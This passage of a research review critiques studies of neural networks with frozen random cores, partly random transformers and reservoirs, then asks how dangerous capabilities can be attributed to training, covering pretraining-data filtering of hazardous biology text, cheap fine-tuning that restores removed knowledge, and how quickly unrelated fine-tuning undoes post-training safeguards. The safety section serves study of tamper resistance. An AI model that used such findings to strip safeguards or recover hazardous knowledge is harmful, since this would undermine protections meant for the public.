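The last two rows do not support the headline. The flower classifier and the model it was compared with both kept some weights from pretraining on ImageNet. With a fully random core, the classifier's accuracy was only about 54%. A model trained from scratch on the same 2,040 photographs might also have done badly, but Hazan and colleagues give no score for one. They also call the film-review model a pretrained DistilBERT, but their detailed description is of a smaller network that uses only DistilBERT's tokeniser. The network's 10 million weights fit the second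 description, since DistilBERT has about 66 million.

On WikiText-103, the perplexity (the effective number of equally likely next tokens) is about 52 with the random core and about 23 with full training. Hazan and colleagues tested five sizes, and the gap in loss grew from 0.63 at the smallest to 0.94 at 300 million parameters, then shrank to 0.79 at the largest, which they label 900M. They suggest that the gap will close at larger scales, but two successive decreases, mostly from single runs, are weak evidence for that. Part of the gap may come from the training method. At 300 million parameters and rank r = 32, dividing the adapter's output by √r instead of r reduced perplexity on held-out text from 160 to 114.

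They also argue that a large random core makes each trained parameter more valuable. The 900M model with 3.6 million adapter weights reached a loss of 3.95, while a fully trained model with about 2.4 million weights reached only 5.01. However, this count leaves out the token vectors, which were also trained. They add 53 million numbers (32,000 tokens at a width of 1,664), bringing the 900M model's trained total to about 57 million. A fully trained model with 30 million weights in all reached 3.76. With the token vectors included, the comparison favours training a small network fully over adapting a large random one.

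### Testing whether the core contributes

In the paper's most informative control, run on MNIST, Hazan and colleagues set the random matrices to zero, which leaves only the adapters and the trained output layer. They also trained some networks with a random core and removed the core afterwards.

| Adapter rank | Random core | Core set to zero | Core removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1–89.3% | 82.9% | 82.6% |
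| 2 | 90.6–92.7% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| 4 | 93.6–95.4% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| 8 | 95.4–96.8% | 96.3% | 96.3% |

The ranges cover networks of different sizes. At rank 1 the core seems to help a little, but from rank 2 upwards it makes almost no difference. The adapters can do the task alone, so the high score isn't evidence that a random core computes anything useful for recognising digits.

Hazan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training makes use of the core, because β stayed positive in every architecture with a fixed core. Its median was about 0.91 in their language models and 0.99 in the flower classifier. This is weak evidence because β starts at 1, and it may have stayed near 1 only because changing it would have done little to reduce the loss. β also stayed positive on MNIST, where removing the core barely hurt performance.

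β did fall towards zero in one experiment, in which Hazan and colleagues drew new random matrices while the adapters were still training. With a rank-2 adapter on MNIST, a new core for each pass through the data reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 68.0%. Using four different cores within each batch reduced it to 41.5%. They conclude that the adapters need a stable core. But a rank-2 adapter with no core at all scores 91.0%, so a constantly changing core does more harm than a missing one. The result shows that adapters fit themselves to a particular core, and that training can reduce β when the core gets in the way.

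Their test with other random cores has a similar limitation. They drew the weights in 22 ways, from bell curves to a choice of only two values, and the average accuracies at rank 8 differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. The exact weights therefore do not matter on MNIST. But a zero core does equally well there, so the test does not show whether the weights would matter on a task that needs the core.

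Another experiment shows that a random core can affect the result. Hazan and colleagues trained one adapter with three random cores, using the digits 1 to 3 with the first core, 4 to 6 with the second and 7 to 9 with the third. With each core installed, the adapter recognised 97–99% of the digits assigned to that core. The core acted as a switch between three classifiers, and training had put the information for all three into the adapter and the output layer.

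On PhysioNet, the LottaLoRA system with rank-1 adapters has 3,482 trained parameters and an AUROC of 0.832. A network of the same type with only 2,210 weights, all trained, scores 0.831. The trained part of the LottaLoRA system is therefore larger than an entire network that does the task almost equally well, so the result is not evidence that the random core contributes to performance.

A better experiment would fit the same adapter to a zero core, a random core and a trained core on every task. The zero-core score would measure what the adapter can do alone. The improvement with the random core would measure the contribution of random computation, and the further improvement with the trained core would measure the contribution of learned computation. Of the seven tasks on which a random core came close to full training, only MNIST has a zero-core score.

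### One trainable number on the logits

Tan and colleagues tested whether an adapter needs a pretrained core to store information. They attached the same rank-16 adapter to three frozen models with the same architecture. One had random weights, one was trained on WikiText, and one was trained on an artificial Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the previous one. The token vectors, which also serve as the readout, stayed frozen. The table gives bits per trained parameter after 64,000 steps.

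| Frozen model | Output scale frozen | Output scale trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.71 | 3.23 |
| Markov chain | 2.13 | 2.69 |
| WikiText | 2.80 | 2.96 |

With the output scale frozen, the adapter stores about four times as much on the WikiText model as on the random one. When one extra number that multiplies all the output scores is also trained, the adapter stores more on the random model than on either trained model. The fourfold gap is therefore not evidence that storage relies on features from pretraining.

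These output scores, called logits, become probabilities through softmax. Each logit is the inner product of the final state with a token's vector. In the random model, the last normalisation gives the state a length of about √192, or 13.9, and each token vector has a length of about 0.28. No logit can therefore exceed about 3.8. If one token reaches that limit while the other 2,047 have logits near zero, its probability is

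e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047) ≈ 2%

Encoding a token with this probability takes about 5.5 bits instead of 11, so the adapter can save at most half the bits per token, however well it has stored the sequence. Multiplying the logits by 5 would raise their limit to 19 and allow a probability of almost 100%. The pretrained models have already learned to produce larger logits, up to about 18 for the Markov model and 27 for the WikiText model.

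The limit explains only part of the drop to 0.71. The 2,048 training sequences contain 1.44 million bits, and half of that would still be 3.7 bits per adapter parameter. But reaching the limit requires a final state that points exactly along the correct token's vector at every position. A state whose logit is only half the maximum saves less than 3 bits per token. A trainable scale lets the model give high probabilities without exact alignment.

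The random model with the extra number also stored more than the WikiText model without it when other adapters were used. It stored 2–7% more with four kinds of adapter and 31% more with adapters on attention matrices. One possible reason is that training must first undo the WikiText model's existing predictions. Before any adapter training, encoding a random sequence with those predictions takes 1,165 bits, and training must reduce this by 461 bits before the count of memorised bits rises above zero.

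Comparisons of random and trained cores should therefore give both a trainable output scale, or tune the scale for each. Englert and Lazić found a similar problem with normalisation in image networks, but here changing a single number, the output scale, reverses the ranking. The same problem may also affect older results. *Memorization for Good* (2023) reports that a pretrained GPT-2 could memorise random data with 1,000 trainable parameters, while a randomly initialised one could not do so efficiently. Small logits may have contributed to that failure.

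Zhong and Andreas measured low storage in random transformers, 0.41 bits per trained parameter. Small readout vectors are a less likely explanation here, because the readout was trained and its vectors could grow. A more plausible cause is that their tables had one vector for each number, but each answer depended on a pair of numbers, and only the random core could combine the two.

Readings depend on training time as well as scale. In Tan and colleagues' main experiments, they were 14–34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000, so a short run partly measures how fast an adapter learns. The core's earlier training can change that speed. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained to memorise random sequences need fewer presentations to memorise new ones.

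### Soft prompts

The soft prompt in Tan and colleagues' experiment had 36,480 trained numbers but stored only about 6,900 bits, equivalent to ten of its 64 training sequences. This was a single run on a small pretrained model. Under Hsu and Lai's theorem, a long enough prompt can store as many samples as a function requires, but prompts found by ordinary training may hold much less than their size suggests.

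Larger cores can make better use of a prompt. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vector for each text to make a frozen language model reproduce it. On sequences of random words, one vector shortened the model's code for the text by about 500 bits with Pythia-160M and 4,500 with Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama vector has 4,096 numbers, so it saved about 1.1 bits per number. This figure is not strictly comparable with 0.19, because Kuratov and colleagues measured the saving against the model's code length without the vector, which can exceed the entropy of the text.

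In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut pretrained models down to their first few layers, then trained them a little further to repair the damage. A single vector could reproduce more text when the model had more layers or was wider. So how much a soft prompt can usefully store depends partly on the frozen core that decodes it. Both groups used pretrained cores, so their results don't show how well a large random core would decode a prompt.

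### Storage and generalisation

Random strings are useful for measuring storage because knowledge gained in pretraining, such as grammar or chemistry, does not help to predict a uniformly random token. For the same reason, equal storage on random and pretrained cores is not evidence that the two would generalise equally well. Tan and colleagues show that pretraining is unnecessary for storing arbitrary sequences in an adapter. They did not test whether an adapter on their random model could answer questions or apply a rule to new cases.

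With the same kind of core, the amount a model can store also doesn't always match how well it performs a task. Zhong and Andreas's random transformers stored few arbitrary facts but, at a larger width, solved retrieval and ten-digit addition perfectly. Conversely, Tarasov and colleagues found that a vector that perfectly reproduced a passage made models worse at using that passage. When the vector was placed before the original text, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately, and performance on tasks that required a written answer almost collapsed.

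Even stored text may be hard to retrieve. In the same study, vectors let Llama-3.1-8B predict 99.1% of tokens correctly when it was given the correct preceding tokens, but only 0.4% when it had to continue from its own output. The errors were mainly in the first two tokens, and they made the output after them wrong too. Code length is also calculated assuming correct preceding tokens, so a model may have memorised many bits of a text and still be unable to recite it.

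Training on a real task may use very little of an adapter's capacity. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, using a pretrained Qwen model that already solved 77% of such problems. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter it could have held more than 4 million bits. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy to between 93.5% and 96%, and the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to those examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own correct answers, reached 94% with about 57 bits. Both counts exclude what the adapter learned about addition in general. Excess description length, a measure proposed for distinguishing elicitation from teaching, is meant to capture more of what training adds.

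The training signal also limits how much information the trained part can carry. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt supplies one bit, correct or incorrect, training supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters learned as well as full training did in these experiments. Under the one-bit assumption, the adapter's parameter count is a large overestimate of the information it could have gained from this training.

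## Whether random cores support language and reasoning

A random core can add ten-digit numbers perfectly, but audits deal with models that read instructions, write text and carry out plans. Language has been harder for random cores. On simple children's stories, the loss of Zhong and Andreas's random core was almost twice that of a fully trained model. Other researchers have studied which parts of a transformer can stay random without making its language worse, and whether larger random networks do better.

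### Three partly random transformers

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard Llama-style transformer with three versions that each keep one component at its initial random values.

- Frozen-QK fixes the query and key matrices, which determine where each position attends. Training adjusts the value matrices, the MLPs and the embeddings.
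- Frozen-MLP fixes the MLPs and trains everything else.
- MixiT replaces the attention pattern with a fixed random one. Each position keeps its own vector and adds a random combination of the vectors at other positions, using the same weights for every input. Training adjusts everything except this pattern.

Dong and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each task. The last two rows of the table give log perplexity, the loss on the next token, so lower is better. Fineweb-edu is a collection of educational web pages. A dash marks tasks for which they give no Frozen-MLP score.

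| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Chains of up to 16 lookups | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.6% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Bracket balancing | 95.8% | – | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Yelp: is a review positive? | 90.6% | – | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Wikitext (log perplexity) | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
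| Fineweb-edu (log perplexity) | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive on language. That is fair for Fineweb-edu, where its perplexity is about 24, compared with 21 for the standard model. A perplexity of 24 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely tokens. On Wikitext, Frozen-QK is considerably worse than the standard model, at 22 compared with 16. MixiT does much worse on both datasets, with about 59 on Fineweb-edu and 42 on Wikitext.

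MixiT nevertheless has the best score on the Yelp reviews. Its attention pattern doesn't depend on what the words are, so the task evidently doesn't require a model to look up one word on the basis of another. Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT to find out whether a task needs attention that responds to its input. An auditor could use it the same way to check what a language benchmark measures. A good text-classification score is weak evidence that a random core can handle language in general.

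### Induction heads with frozen queries and keys

The large difference between Frozen-QK and MixiT on retrieval comes from induction heads, which perform the two-step lookup that Zhong and Andreas also saw in their random transformers. The first head copies each marker into the state of the value after it, and the second attends to the value whose copied marker matches the query. Dong and colleagues show this pattern in the attention maps of a Frozen-QK model.

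A simplified calculation, which ignores normalisation and position, shows how the matching can work with random queries and keys. Let e_a be the token vector of marker a, V the trained matrix through which the first head copies a marker, and M = W_Q W_Kᵀ the frozen matrix in the second head. When the query is marker a, the score for a value that follows marker b is

e_a M Vᵀ e_bᵀ

Training has to make this large when a and b are the same marker and small otherwise. It can't change M, but it can adapt V to M. If Vᵀ were a multiple of the inverse of M, the two would cancel and leave the inner product of e_a and e_b, which is large for identical markers and close to zero for markers with nearly perpendicular vectors. M has no full inverse, because its rank is at most the width of one head. But in the two-layer retrieval models that width is 256 and there are only about 128 markers to tell apart,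 so a suitable V almost always exists.

The first head also has to attend to the previous token. Llama models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Training can probably give the token vectors a shared component that makes the frozen matrices score the previous token highest.

In MixiT, a marker at position 7 contributes to the final position with the same weight whether or not it matches the query, so no induction head can form. Dong and colleagues argue that MixiT cannot approximate the required function because its mixing step is linear in the input. That argument covers only the mixing step, however. MixiT's trained MLPs are nonlinear, and a wide enough MLP could in principle compute the match from a mixture of all 61 tokens. In practice, MixiT scored 11.2%, slightly below the roughly 13% that a model would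 get by picking one of the listed values at random.

Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer of Frozen-QK, with suitable value matrices and a suitable MLP, can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs. But in the experiments, Frozen-QK's accuracy falls sooner than the standard model's as the lists get longer.

### How much of Frozen-QK is random

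Frozen-QK is far from having a random core. Dong and colleagues repeated Zhong and Andreas's memorisation test and reported how many weights they trained.

| Model | Trained weights | Associations recalled | Bits per trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |

The paper's text gives 1.13 for Frozen-QK and 2.25 for Frozen-MLP, but the table differs, and only the table's values match the recall rates and weight counts. The standard model recalled everything, so its 2.98 is the highest value the test could give, and its real capacity may be larger.

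Frozen-QK trains 92% as many weights as the standard model here. In a Llama layer with the proportions that Dong and colleagues use, the query and key matrices hold about an eighth of the weights, so most of the language model is trained too. Its good perplexity shows that a language model can perform well without training those matrices, but it is little evidence about a transformer whose value matrices and MLPs are also random.

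But the number of trained weights doesn't explain the language results. MixiT trains slightly more weights than Frozen-QK in the memorisation test and stores almost as much, but its loss on Fineweb-edu is 1.03 higher than the standard model's, while Frozen-QK's is 0.11 higher. Language modelling seems to require attention that depends on the words, even if the matrices that compute it are random.

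### Freezing attention and MLPs together

Bogoychev's *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) comes closer to a real random core. He trained a language model with 38 million parameters on 78 million sentences from news articles, with different combinations of its parts frozen at their random values. Its token vectors also serve as the readout.

| Trained part | Share of parameters trained | Perplexity |
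|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 37.4 |
| Token vectors and MLPs | 81% | 47.5 |
| Token vectors and attention | 64% | 50.3 |
| Attention and MLPs | 53% | 118.4 |
| Token vectors | 46% | 131.7 |
| MLPs | 36% | 157.3 |
| Attention | 18% | 209.3 |

After conversion to loss, freezing attention at random values adds 0.24 and freezing the MLPs adds 0.30. If these effects simply added up, freezing both would add about 0.54, but it adds 1.26, close to the gap of 1.29 that Zhong and Andreas measured on children's stories. This is probably because trained MLPs can make up for much of what random attention lacks, and trained attention can do the same for random MLPs. Experiments that freeze one component at a time therefore underestimate what training contributes to the core as a whole.

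Bogoychev tested a 213-million-parameter model for translating between Turkish and English, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The model scored 24.3 when fully trained, 22.3 with random attention and 23.2 with random MLPs. It scored only 4.4 when both were random and the token vectors were trained.

Bogoychev also tested whether the random weights improved the score, a control that most studies of random networks lack. He replaced them with diagonal matrices, which largely pass their input through unchanged. Replacing the random attention weights lowered the score from 22.3 to 19.4, so they had contributed something. Replacing the random MLP weights made almost no difference (23.2 and 22.9), which suggests that the trained attention did not depend on them.

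In *Reservoir Transformers*, Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) placed random layers between trained ones, so that each trained layer could act as a readout for the random layer below it. On English–German translation, a fully trained 24-layer encoder reached a BLEU score of 24.69, and one with four of its layers random reached 25.11. They also pretrained versions of RoBERTa with some random layers, which did better than the ordinary version on two language tasks after fine-tuning.

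Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up training, and they trained 89% of the weights in the 24-layer model. Their results show that trained layers can compensate for a few random ones and may even benefit from them. They also found that random layers without attention usually worked best, and concluded that any attention in a model should be trained. This is compatible with Frozen-QK, which trains the value matrices that Shen and colleagues froze.

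In *Frozen in Time*, Singh, Sharma and colleagues (2025) later alternated random and trained layers in the same way, but made every second layer random, a much larger share. Their models forecast numerical series such as electricity use and weather, so the results don't show whether language models would work with as many random layers. Singh, Sharma and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues as having matched BERT's accuracy with half the training compute, but Shen and colleagues reported that random layers left the compute for pretraining RoBERTa about the same and reduced it by up to about 30% for translation.

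### Reservoirs as language models

Reservoirs offer a stricter test because researchers train only the readout. Köster and Uchida compared a plain reservoir, a reservoir with an attention-based readout, and a transformer, each in five sizes with about 15,000 to 155,000 trained weights. They used nine million characters of Shakespeare, and each network had to predict the next character, out of 59 possible ones, from the previous 32. The input encodings were random in both kinds of reservoir and trained in the transformer.

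| Largest model of each kind | Trained weights | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reservoir, 2,600 units | 153,459 | 2.01 |
| Reservoir with attention-based readout, 160 units | 155,459 | 1.73 |
| Transformer | 155,803 | 1.67 |

The plain reservoir's loss corresponds to a choice among about 7.5 equally likely characters, and the transformer's to about 5.3. The reservoir did worse even though it had far more weights in total than the transformer, including up to 6.8 million random connections.

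The second reservoir performs almost as well as the transformer, but most of its weights are trained. A small neural network computes new readout weights for every character from the reservoir's state. The reservoir's 160 units have at most 25,600 random connections, one sixth as many as the trained weights. Köster and Uchida did not test the same trained readout on the last few characters without a reservoir, so it is unclear how much the random part contributes.

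They report that both reservoirs train and generate text far faster than the transformer. Their timings exclude the time spent running the reservoir itself, because they assume optical hardware could run it almost instantly. On an ordinary computer, a fully connected reservoir of 2,600 units needs about 6.8 million multiplications per character, more than forty times the number of weights in the transformer.

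*Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale* (Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for a random core on language. Echo state networks with large internal states, trained on about 100 million words, matched or outperformed a transformer at judging whether sentences are grammatical. Zeng and Lee's random RoBERTa did badly on grammar, but it was trained only on the labelled examples for that task. But grammar is a limited part of language, and a model can judge it well without knowing many facts or following an argument.

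Reservoirs are hard to enlarge because each state depends on the previous one, which rules out processing a text in parallel, and because a fully connected reservoir of N units needs N² connections. *ParalESN* (Pinna, Lagomarsini et al., 2026) addresses both problems with a linear reservoir in which each unit feeds back only to itself. This design needs only N recurrent connections and can compute many time steps at once. The paper proves that it keeps the echo state property and the universality of ordinary echo state networks. The design makes much larger reservoirs practical, but that doesn't mean they would be good at language.

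A larger language model with "reservoir" in its name is almost entirely trained. In *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model*, Shiratsuchi, Tanaka and Tamukoh (2025) replaced some of the trained matrices in a 374-million-parameter recurrent design with fixed random ones, and trained each version on 15 billion tokens. In their most random version, only 4 million of 303 million parameters are fixed. That count somewhat understates the role of the random matrices, because all layers share them and they replace about 75 million trained weights.

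The loss rose from 2.995 to 3.153, and the average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 40.3% to 39.4%. Shiratsuchi and colleagues call this comparable performance, but on two of the benchmarks even the original model scored slightly below guessing, so a decline could hardly show up there. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage and where guessing gives 25%, the score fell from 34.0% to 30.6%, a loss of more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

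### The largest tests so far

The largest mostly random network tested on language in published work appears to be the 900-million-parameter transformer of Hazan and colleagues. Its loss was still much higher than that of its fully trained counterpart. Bektursun used a random core of more than two billion weights but did not test it on language.

Adding layers to a random core may not help. Dong and colleagues trained only the embeddings and readout of random transformers on ten-digit addition and found that accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 23.5% with eight and 22.9% with sixteen. They attribute this to rank collapse, in which the vectors for different tokens grow more alike with each layer until they are barely distinguishable. On Wikitext, the covariance between the final vectors of different tokens was about 25 times as high with 32 layers as with two.

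MixiT solved the addition task at all three depths, and its covariance hardly changed. Dong and colleagues attribute this to how they scaled its random weights to keep signals stable. But MixiT also has trained MLPs and value matrices, which could have corrected a collapse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling. A deep random core with equally careful scaling and only its embeddings trained would test that effect better. Such a model might perform considerably better than the deep random transformers tried so far.

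The closest task to multi-step reasoning in this research is a chain of lookups tested by Dong and colleagues. The model takes the last token in a sequence, finds its previous occurrence, moves to the token that followed it there, and repeats this up to 16 times. Frozen-QK scores 96.7%, which shows that random queries and keys can support a long chain of dependent steps. But every step applies the same rule, the sequences have only 100 tokens, and most of the model's weights are trained. Dong and colleagues leave more complex reasoning to future work.

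No published experiment appears to have tested a mostly random language model on mathematical word problems, writing working programs, using tools, or any task that takes many actions. Dong and colleagues' language models also read only 256 tokens at a time, and Shiratsuchi and colleagues' only 128, whereas an agent working on a software project must keep track of many thousands.

Frontier models in late 2026 work as agents for long periods, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics. Hazan and colleagues' largest random-core model would almost certainly fail at such work, but a fully trained model of the same size would probably fail at most of it too. To measure how much a trained core contributes to these abilities, researchers would need to test a random-core model at a size where a fully trained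 model succeeds.

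## Whether a dangerous capability can be attributed to training

If a language model can help with a dangerous task, training caused that in a trivial sense, because the same network with its initial random weights would produce gibberish. Attributing the capability to training is useful only if we specify which training we mean and what we are comparing the model with. A developer choosing what to leave out of the next model's training data needs a different comparison from a regulator deciding whether the original developer or someone who later modified the model is responsible.

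### Four comparisons

The claim that training caused a capability means that the model would have lacked it if training had differed in some stated way. Researchers use at least four alternatives to the actual training, which involve pretraining, post-training and the seed. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant. The seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, here the initial weights and usually the order of the data.

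| Comparison model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Same architecture with a random core and a stated trained part | Did the core have to be trained at all? |
| Same training without certain data | Did the capability depend on those data? |
| Same base model without post-training | Did post-training add the capability or bring it out? |
| Same recipe with another seed | Would the recipe produce the capability again? |

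Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of four-option questions about maritime law. A random core with a trained readout scores 26%, the same model trained without legal texts scores 45%, and its base model scores 60%. Retraining with other seeds gives scores between 50% and 82%. The random core would score 26% whichever documents the model had learned maritime law from, so the developer cannot use that result to decide what to filter. Nor does it show whether post-training mattered or whether the developer drew a lucky seed.

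### Knowledge and procedure

For some capabilities, an auditor can predict the result of the random-core comparison. Random weights are drawn without using any data, so they contain no information about the world. If a model with a random core and a trained part states facts correctly more often than chance, the facts came from the trained part, the prompt or clues in the questions. A capability that depends on facts therefore needs data containing them. A procedure such as copying a word or finding a matching entry works the same way whatever the words or entries are, so a random core may supply much of it.

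Zhong and Andreas's retrieval and memorisation tasks provide a harmless test, since in both the model must give the value that belongs to a key. Random cores did perfectly on retrieval, where the pairs are in the input, but recalled few pairs in memorisation, where the model must have stored them. The comparison is imperfect because the random cores differed in width. But if a pair was missing from the training data, even a fully trained model of any width could only guess the value, with a 1 in 512 chance of being right.

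Dangerous capabilities probably combine facts with procedures far more complex than a lookup. Training almost certainly builds those procedures, but it is much harder to say which data are responsible.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses influence functions to estimate how much each training document affected an answer, without retraining the model. On average, the models relied less on individual documents when reasoning than when answering factual questions. Documents also tended to have similar influence on questions that required the same procedure with different numbers, which suggests that the models had learned the procedure from them. If many documents each teach a little of a procedure, removing any one group of them may have little effect.

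Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from training on security tasks. If so, a developer could not filter out that training without giving up much of what makes the model useful.

### Training without the hazardous text

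The best evidence from experiments that change the training data concerns knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text on hazardous biology and some with that text filtered out. All had the same architecture and trained on 550 billion tokens. To keep the totals equal, the filtered models saw some of the remaining text more than once.

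The stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of keywords, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weaker filter did the same for most of training, but in the final stage, which uses higher-quality text, it restored flagged documents that a small trained classifier judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test that serves as a harmless stand-in. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, close to the score of about 50% at which they stopped training the unfiltered model. The longest-answer rule serves as a null model and shows that a raw score near 50% is weak evidence of knowledge. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second version of the test in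 which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options.

On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general abilities, including school and college biology, showed no clear decline. Since the architecture, training method and amount of text were the same, the missing documents are the obvious explanation. A random-core control could not have isolated the effect of those documents, because it would have removed the school and college biology too.

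O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the knowledge back in with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models in which post-training had suppressed the knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the post-training safeguards but did not affect the filtered models. This suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights after post-training suppressed it, whereas the filtered models had never acquired it.

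The filtered models recovered much of their performance when given the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the facts but not the procedure for finding an answer in a passage, the same division as in the two lookup tasks. Missing knowledge is therefore a weaker safeguard when a model has a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can use such a tool could also look up the information directly, so the model may add little.

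O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering training data to work better on some kinds of behaviour than on others. Models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxicity did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

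### What slow relearning measures

The amount of fine-tuning a model needs to relearn a capability is a doubtful measure of how much that capability depended on the data removed from training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and, at intervals, also trained some models against medical knowledge. At one billion weights, the models given this extra training needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as models with filtering alone to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the medical text from the main training data in both cases, so the missing text does not explain the difference.

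Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, also dispute that missing information alone explains the slow relearning in *Deep Ignorance*. The original comparison still holds, because the filtered models lacked the knowledge when training ended. But their objection means an auditor should not use the number of fine-tuning steps to measure how much knowledge was missing.

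Relearning can also be cheap in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable data. That condition matters because O'Brien and colleagues used a test and related text collections that cost over $200,000 to make.

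In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues trained specialised biological models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering a domain out of the training data lowered performance on that domain, more so in larger models, and barely changed performance elsewhere. Fine-tuning on the removed data recovered the lost performance for at most about $80. Both results support attributing the ability to training, because the models lacked it until they were trained on the relevant data.

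### The same recipe with another seed

Anyone who compares one model trained with certain data to one trained without them assumes that repeating either run would give much the same result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training many copies of small models, varying only the random seed.

In one task, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies of a transformer at each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. Above a minimum size, the copies split into a group that handled the longer numbers well and a group that did badly, with few in between. The share of successes rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump if one model fell into the lower group and the next larger one into the higher.

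They found a similar split in English grammar. The training sentences fit both the correct rule for forming questions and a simpler wrong one. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguished the two, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%. The models had the same architecture and training data, so neither can explain why some succeeded and others failed.

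Fully pretraining a larger language model 80 times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its readout with random values, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

| Share of multiple-choice questions in the training mix | Accuracy across 80 seeds |
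|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All around or above 25% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the models near 0% were failing to answer in the required format. The split among models trained on the 10% mixture is therefore mainly about format, not knowledge. It did not appear in the training loss, so a developer watching only the loss would miss it. Larger models were more consistent, and at 1.5 billion weights every copy trained on the 10% mixture scored around or above 25%.

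Other evidence suggests that most aspects of training vary much less. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes up to 410 million weights, and finds that training is highly consistent apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models with different seeds make increasingly similar predictions late in training, while smaller models never do. Predictions converged less reliably for rare words and words that carry content than for common ones. This is a reason for caution about specialised knowledge, which often depends on rare words.

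*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-weight models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the initial weights varied. The random initial weights can therefore partly determine what full training produces, which a simple division between architecture and training leaves out.

A single run is especially weak evidence when a capability appears in only some runs. Suppose half of all runs develop it and filtering has no effect. With one run of each kind, there is a one in four chance that only the unfiltered model will have the capability, making the filter look effective. With three runs of each kind, the chance that all three unfiltered models have it and none of the filtered ones do is one in 64.

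Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, build this uncertainty into the definition of influence. The usual definition treats the influence of an example z as the change in some measurement m when training leaves z out:

influence(z) = m(model trained on all data) − m(model trained without z)

Training is random, so each term on the right is one draw from a distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of results with z and without it. In a small demonstration, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made results vary much more between runs. An auditor checking for a dangerous capability might care more about the share of runs that show it rising from 1% to 10% than about the average score.

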